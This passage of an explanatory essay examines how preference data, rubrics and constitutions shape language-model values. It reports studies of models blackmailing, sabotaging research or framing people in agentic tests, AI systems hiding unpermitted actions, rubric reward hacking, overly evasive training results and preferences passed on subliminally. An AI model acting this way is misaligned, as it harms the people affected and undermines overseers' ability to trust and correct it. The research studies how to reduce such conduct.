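| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
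| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The annotators tended to vote against responses that mentioned sustainability, though nobody had told them to and three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions in those pairs, so the annotators were probably rejecting digressions. A model trained on their votes could still learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant.

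On LMArena, many of the losing answers had correctly refused a toxic request. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, then trained a new scoring model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing gives 25), and other scores hardly changed.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices. In 60.4 per cent of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive ones. Comparisons therefore contain much of what people say about their reasons, even without written explanations. The 32 features captured only about two thirds of the predictive gain of an ordinary scoring model. Some of the rest may come from qualities that are hard to describe briefly.

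How developers produce the answers in a dataset also affects what it can teach a model. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers differed more in content because they came from one model that researchers prompted to give answers with diverse values.

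### Training against a rubric

Rubrics let developers train a model on open-ended tasks that have no single correct answer. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, developers also use them alongside automatic checks, for example to penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied them to questions in medicine and science. A language model wrote the criteria for each question, and a second model judged whether each answer met them. In its simplest form, the reward is

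$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The judge makes a separate decision on each criterion, but the model being trained receives only the total.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. Its seven criteria cover points such as the formula, a safe dose and the steps of the calculation. None covers length or clarity, so an answer twice as long as necessary can still get full marks.

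The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs shown here, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up weighted scores for each criterion.

| Training signal | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4 |
| An overall mark from a judge | 23.9 |
| An overall mark from a judge who sees an expert answer | 31.7 |
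| Rubrics that a model wrote | 32.0 |
| Rubrics that a model wrote after seeing an expert answer | 35.9 |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8 |

Rubrics did much better than demonstrations here, but the training methods also differed. The model trained on demonstrations imitated fixed answers, while the others tried many answers and received a score for each. The test also marks answers against doctors' rubrics, so it favours models trained on rubrics and cannot detect harm to qualities that no rubric lists. Rubric training also improved results on a multiple-choice science exam, so the benefit was not limited to tests scored with rubrics.

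Listing more criteria raised the score somewhat, from 34.9 per cent with only the essential criteria to 37.2 per cent with full rubrics. Using one general list for every question worked less well than using a separate list for each.

### When an unlisted quality falls to zero

Suppose a chatbot has limited space for an answer. It uses a share $a$ of the space to cover the points on the rubric and the rest to explain them plainly, which the rubric does not mention. With diminishing returns, coverage $L$ and plainness $U$ might be

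$$L=\sqrt{a}, \qquad U=\sqrt{1-a}+\rho\sqrt{a}.$$

Here $\rho$ measures how covering more points affects plainness. It is positive if the extra points make the answer easier to follow and negative if they clutter it. Readers value $L+U$, but the rubric rewards only $L$, so the highest-scoring answer uses all its space for coverage ($a=1$).

| Effect of coverage on plainness ($\rho$) | Plainness under the rubric | Value to readers under the rubric | Best possible value |
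|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.89 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.70 | 1.22 |

If coverage doesn't affect plainness, plainness falls to zero. A positive link protects it in part, and a negative link pushes it below zero.

Adding plainness to the rubric with a small weight $w$ does not restore much of it. When $\rho=0$, the best-scoring answer then has

$$U=\frac{w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}},$$

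which is about 0.1 for a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.71 in the answer readers would prefer. With constant instead of diminishing returns ($L=a$ and $U=1-a$), plainness would stay at zero for any weight below 1.

In this example, the unlisted quality suffers because it competes with the listed ones for space. An unlisted quality that doesn't compete with them may survive. Even one that does compete may partly survive, because real training starts from a model that already explains things fairly well and stops before reaching the optimum. But a quality may be lost even if it usually accompanies a listed one in human writing. Careful people may both cover every point and explain each one well, but a model can learn to cover the points without explaining them well.

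### What happened to unlisted qualities

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a rubric score can rise without a real improvement. The judge may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, often made errors. Of the medical criteria it newly marked as met, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39 per cent early in training and 65 per cent later. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Typical errors included marking a two-part requirement as met when the response satisfied only one part.

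The better judge did not fix the omissions. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Based on a correlation, the researchers suggest this happened because most criteria reward including something, which favors longer answers with more claims.

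Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tracked the parts of the score during training. They sorted the criteria for general chat into five aspects: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. Each prompt's rubric covered two to five of these. As the total score rose, the communication style score stagnated and the conciseness score fell steadily. Some rubrics did include conciseness, so this resembles the case of a small weight $w$ more than a complete omission.

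The first remedy compares answers on each aspect separately and then gives the aspects equal weight, however many criteria each has. On a chat test, this raised the average score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5, compared with 61.8 for the original model. The gain was only 1.9 points in medicine, where the weights were already more even.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes another remedy, ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that a model can't rely on fixed templates. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, it raised the chat score to as high as 69.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead groups criteria into sets that an answer must meet together, so that strength on one can't make up for failure on another. These methods change how the listed criteria count, but they don't add any that the rubric's writer left out.

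Xia and colleagues' second remedy uses comparisons to fill that gap. They took a scoring model trained on people's choices and removed the part of its score that the rubric's aspects could predict. They then rewarded what was left, which reflects qualities that people prefer but the rubric doesn't cover. This worked better than using either signal alone or adding the two. The remainder could also contain preferences that developers don't want, such as LMArena voters' dislike of refusals.

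### Selecting a concept and forming one

Feedback in words mostly selects which of a model's existing concepts guide its answers, and it seldom has to create new ones. Before anyone corrects a chatbot's answers, its training text has usually included the word "condescending" and many examples of condescending writing. By contrast, when developers train CLIP from scratch, captions are the only text from which it can learn what words refer to.

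The evidence for this is indirect. Scheurer and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 models could remove particular offensive words from a sentence when asked. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for a model with 6.7 billion and 1.7 per cent for one with a billion. The first version of the study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), also found that a comment was of little use to a model that could not already make the requested change. Much smaller models can follow such requests today.

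Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how likely the model was to give those answers without the rubric. During training, this likelihood rose and fell closely with the stronger judges' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. We would expect this if rubric training mainly teaches a model to do unprompted what it can already do when told, although a correlation cannot rule out that the model also learns something new.

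Selecting a concept the model already has takes far less information than teaching it a new one. Picking one of 1,000 existing concepts takes about ten bits, which a single comment or a few dozen well-chosen comparisons could supply. This may be why reversing 1,000 choices had such a large effect on Movva and colleagues' safety scores. CLIP's recognition of a concept, by contrast, improved by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples grew tenfold. Even unlimited comparisons can't show which of two concepts is intended if both always favour the same answer.

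Omissions also affect chatbots and CLIP differently. A chatbot that never received feedback on its tone may still understand a user who asks it not to be condescending, so the omission is more likely to harm its default behavior. CLIP, however, cannot match a picture to a word it never learned.

The analogy with captions is closer for qualities that people rarely write about anywhere. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why. If neither the original training text nor the feedback describes what she notices, the model may have no suitable concept to select. It could still learn the concept from her decisions and her choices between answers, but it would need enough of them and access to whatever she was responding to.

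## Teaching values through language

Developers also write documents, called constitutions or model specifications, that describe how a chatbot should behave. Unlike a rubric, such a document applies to every conversation. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does set. It wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out such rules itself. The document has about 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it to train Claude on example answers and to score the answers Claude tries out, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell discuss in *Scaling Laws* (2026). This approach depends on words such as "care" and "honesty" meaning roughly the same to the model as to the people who wrote them.

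### Three ways a principle can fail

Suppose a hospital wants its chatbot not to condescend to patients, and writes a principle to that effect.

| Failure | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept | It cannot tell condescending answers from respectful ones | It still can't after training on labelled examples |
| The text does not point to the concept | The principle says only "be helpful", and the model doesn't connect this with its tone | A more specific principle solves the problem |
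| The text points to a near neighbour | The principle says "be respectful", and the model becomes formal and stops correcting patients' mistakes | Formality and respect call for different answers in some test cases |

CLIP makes roughly parallel errors, in the same order: an image embedding does not record left and right, a chip cannot be retrieved with any word, and a search for "no dog" returns images of dogs.

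### One general principle or many specific ones

Early evidence on all three failures comes from Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. Constitutional AI replaces people's judgements about harm with a model's judgements based on written principles:

1. A model writes two answers to a question.
2. A second model reads both answers and one principle, and estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one.
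3. A third model, the preference model, learns from these estimates to score answers without seeing the principle.
4. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well.

The researchers wrote specific principles against five traits, such as stating a desire for power or a desire to avoid being shut down. They also wrote nine general principles, all versions of "do what's best for humanity". In one comparison, they changed only the principles, not the questions or answers. The 175-billion-parameter preference model trained on general principles recognised several of the traits nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles. Another version, trained on a wider range of questions, was better at recognising ordinary harmful answers than a preference model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harm.

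This is good evidence that a short text can teach a model values that the text does not list. The main exception was an AI's insistence on its own identity. On this trait, the preference model trained with general principles chose the answer the researchers wanted only about 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A model of the same size learned the trait better from specific principles, so the general principles were at fault. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to humanity's good than the other traits. The model's choices may also have been reasonable, since it isn't obvious that an AI harms anyone by claiming an identity.

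Smaller models came closer to lacking the concepts. The researchers trained preference models with 6.4 to 175 billion parameters on the same data, which a 175-billion-parameter model had labelled. Average performance on the traits jumped between 52 and 175 billion parameters. The 52-billion-parameter model trained on specific principles could recognise a stated desire for power fairly well, but did worse on subtler traits such as wanting to keep one's options open. It may have had some grasp of these traits and failed to apply it. The size threshold is mainly of historical interest, because much smaller models are far more capable today.

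When the researchers trained a chatbot with the general principles alone, it began to avoid difficult questions, a behaviour close to "good for humanity" but not the same. For example, when asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it recommended consulting human experts. On a measure of harm that counted only harmful content, this chatbot was the safest of the three tested. On another, based on judgements from people instructed to penalise evasive answers, it fell behind as training continued. Adding human judgements about helpfulness largely solved the problem. The cause may therefore have been the missing helpfulness data as much as the wording of the principles, just as a rubric can harm a quality it doesn't list.

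### Teaching reasons as well as actions

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for teaching values through language. It studies fictional tests in which Claude works as an agent and can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, models typically noted that using someone's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but did it anyway. They had both the concept and the word. They understood the value but did not act on it, so none of the three failures describes this case.

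The researchers concluded that Claude misbehaved mostly because its earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and did not cover work as an agent. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table shows how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
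| None | – | 22 |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with more discussion of ethics | about 30 million | about 3 |
| A larger set with such discussion | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The examples in the second row all showed the assistant behaving well, but training on them reduced misbehaviour by only about a third. To get answers that discussed ethics more, the researchers generated new ones with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to explain why the assistant refused, and training on them reduced misbehaviour much more.

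Kutasov and colleagues also tried the reverse of inoculation. They put "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals" in the training prompt before well-behaved answers, and misbehaviour fell further. On the observed-minus-predicted account, this happens because the prompt makes good behaviour less likely, so the model learns more from the well-behaved answers.

The advice examples are the best evidence that teaching in words can carry over to new situations. In these examples, the user faced a dilemma and Claude only gave advice, whereas in the tests Claude had to act. Training on them also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never used blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

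Most of the benefit depended on one step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without it, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1, so the text clearly mattered. But the model that rewrote the advice was also Claude Sonnet 4, so it could already apply the principles when given them. Training made it more likely to do so unprompted. This is another case of selecting a concept the model already has, and it does not show that a constitution can supply a missing one.

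In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, none written to target the blackmail test. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through later training. The researchers are not sure which features of the stories matter. Any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked, so the gain can't be credited to the constitution's particular values.

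The values also remained partly tied to the name Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a different name. After training on the documents, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. So a model can learn an accurate description of someone's values without fully adopting them.

### Behaviour in new situations

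Success on these tests did not establish how widely such training carries over. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update sets out research priorities and reports no controlled comparison, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it comes from the same company and covers more recent experience, including attempts by AI systems to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

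OpenAI is similarly concerned that a model that looks aligned in internal tests may not be reliably aligned in use, because developers cannot train it on every situation it will meet. The two Anthropic accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training carried over badly. More varied training seems to help. In one of their experiments, behaviour on the agent tests improved faster when they just added descriptions of unneeded software tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety chats.

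Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This matters for training on reasons, because Kutasov and colleagues taught Claude to give users good explanations. A good explanation is evidence that the model can state a value, but it doesn't prove that the value determined what the model did.

### Principles that conflict or leave a choice open

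A model may represent every concept in a specification and still be unable to resolve a conflict between two principles. In early 2025, *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows each of its principles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) then looked for cases where the specification itself gives poor guidance.

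They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and used language models to write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement as

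$$D = \max_{v\in\{1,2\}} \text{SD}\big(r_1^{v},\dots,r_n^{v}\big),$$

where $r_i^{v}$ is the rating of model $i$'s answer on value $v$, and SD is the standard deviation. If $D$ is at least 1.5, some pair of models must differ by at least 3 points, such as one that is neutral about a value and one that strongly favours it.

Of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the twelve models. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so this rate doesn't estimate disagreement in ordinary use. The companies also want different things from their models, so the models could disagree even if every specification were perfectly clear.

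A narrower test avoids much of that problem. Three models judged whether five OpenAI models' answers to 1,000 requests of each kind complied with OpenAI's published specification. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests | All five models pass (%) | All five fail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.1 | 1.1 |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3 | 3.6 |
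| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9 | 5.1 |

If five models give very different answers and none complies with the specification, perhaps no answer could. Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found some in which the specification's principles conflict. For example, when a user asks for information that has legitimate research uses but could also help someone do harm, giving it may break a safety rule, while refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions. The percentages alone don't prove that the specification was at fault, since the five models could also share a flaw from training.

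The judges often disagreed with one another. On average, two judges agreed about 72 per cent of the time. They marked about 40 per cent of answers as failing overall, so judges who marked answers at random at that rate would agree $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 52$ per cent of the time. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx 0.42,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

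One of these disagreements was about omission. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained no false statements. Claude Sonnet 4 failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. Both judges had the concept of accuracy but applied slightly different versions of it, and people could reasonably disagree about this case too.

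In other cases, the specification did not address an important difference between responses. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. The judges passed every response, though some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others offered no alternative.

Adding principles could fill such gaps, but each new principle can also conflict with the existing ones. Twenty principles form 190 pairs, and 100 principles form 4,950. Most pairs will rarely conflict, but no writer could work through every situation where one might.

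### Wrongs without a name

A writer cannot include a value that nobody has put into words. Miranda Fricker describes such a case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly made unwanted advances and touched her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had happened and gave personal reasons. The authorities rejected her claim. In 1975, women preparing to speak out about such experiences chose the term "sexual harassment".

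Fricker calls this disadvantage hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts prevents people from understanding or explaining an important part of their own experience. Such gaps tend to affect people with less power, because they have less influence over which experiences are named. Other philosophers, including Rebecca Mason, have replied that people in Wood's position may understand their experience well enough among themselves but lack a word that others recognise.

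The disagreement matters for language models. A chatbot trained only on text from before 1975 might have been trained on many accounts of sexual harassment that used words like "flirting", so it might apply a principle about treating women fairly at work to equal pay but not to harassment. If Mason is right, women's own accounts could still have taught it the concept, but only if they were in its training text. Adding more text from writers who had ignored the problem would not help, just as a larger LAION did not teach CLIP about position.

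Languages also differ in which social concepts they have words for. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the Korean word "jeong", an affection that develops over time through shared experience and can include hate. They argue that translating it as "affection" loses much of its meaning. Although "jeong" is not strictly a moral term, a principle about how to treat friends could easily depend on it. A chatbot trained on Korean text has probably learned something about jeong, but an English constitution that mentions only "affection" may fail to refer to that concept. This example does not show how models actually behave in different languages.

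General principles make such differences harder to see. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reading of "good for humanity" will be "culture-bound" and will probably depend on its original training text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that this could favour perspectives that are better represented in that text, in ways that are hard to detect before people use the model. Specific principles narrow the possible readings, but they can still reflect the culture of the people who write them.

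### A preference passed on through numbers

Training can also pass on a preference that the training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined when it happens. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, trained a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

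Before training, the model mentioned a wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. When the teacher loved wolves, training could make the student much more likely to name one, but this depended on the "rank" used in LoRA. LoRA leaves a model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on the rank.

| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention a wolf (%) | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

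The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model instead. It also weakened when they removed the standard introduction used in training, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". At rank 32, the figure fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent without it. The effect never appeared for some animals, such as dolphins, or in the Llama 3.1 model. Cloud and colleagues had also found no transfer when teacher and student started from different base models.

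Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way of passing on behaviour, but they tested only models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

Subliminal learning, like the camera traces in image encoders, is evidence against any rule that a model learns only what its training text names. Someone who reads every training example could still miss an unwanted preference. But the student did not learn a new concept from the numbers. It already knew what a wolf was, and the numbers only made it favour wolves. Earlier work that Nief and colleagues describe also fits the observed-minus-predicted account. In that work, the preference passed through numbers where teacher and student would have predicted differently, and excluding those numbers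 from the training loss eliminated the effect.

### From captions to values

None of these experiments removed a word for a value from a model's training text and measured what the model lost. Extending the caption findings to values is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to think the effect could be weaker or stronger for values.

Vocabulary could be a weaker limit on learning values because stories and arguments can show a value without naming it. For example, a novel can portray condescension throughout without using the word.

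The vocabulary limit could be stronger for a model that learns only from text, because it has no pictures to fall back on. If nobody writes about a kind of wrong, the model sees neither its name nor examples of it. Values are also harder to test than visible properties. Researchers can check whether a cup is chipped, but people may disagree about whether an answer is condescending, so a low score could be due to a problem with either the model or the labels.

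Researchers could test directly whether vocabulary limits the concepts a model learns by training three small language models from scratch on nearly the same text. They would delete "condescending", "patronising" and similar words from the first model's text but keep the passages around them, remove those passages entirely from the second's, and remove an equal number of random passages from the third's as a control. They would then test whether a probe can separate condescending answers from respectful ones in each model, and whether each model improves when given a principle against condescension.

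If only the model that lost whole passages failed the probe test, examples of condescension would matter more than the word. If the model that lost only the words passed the probe test but didn't follow the principle, researchers could replace the word with a description, such as "don't talk to patients as if they were children". If that worked, the model would have lacked only the name, and the writer of a constitution could describe the concept instead.
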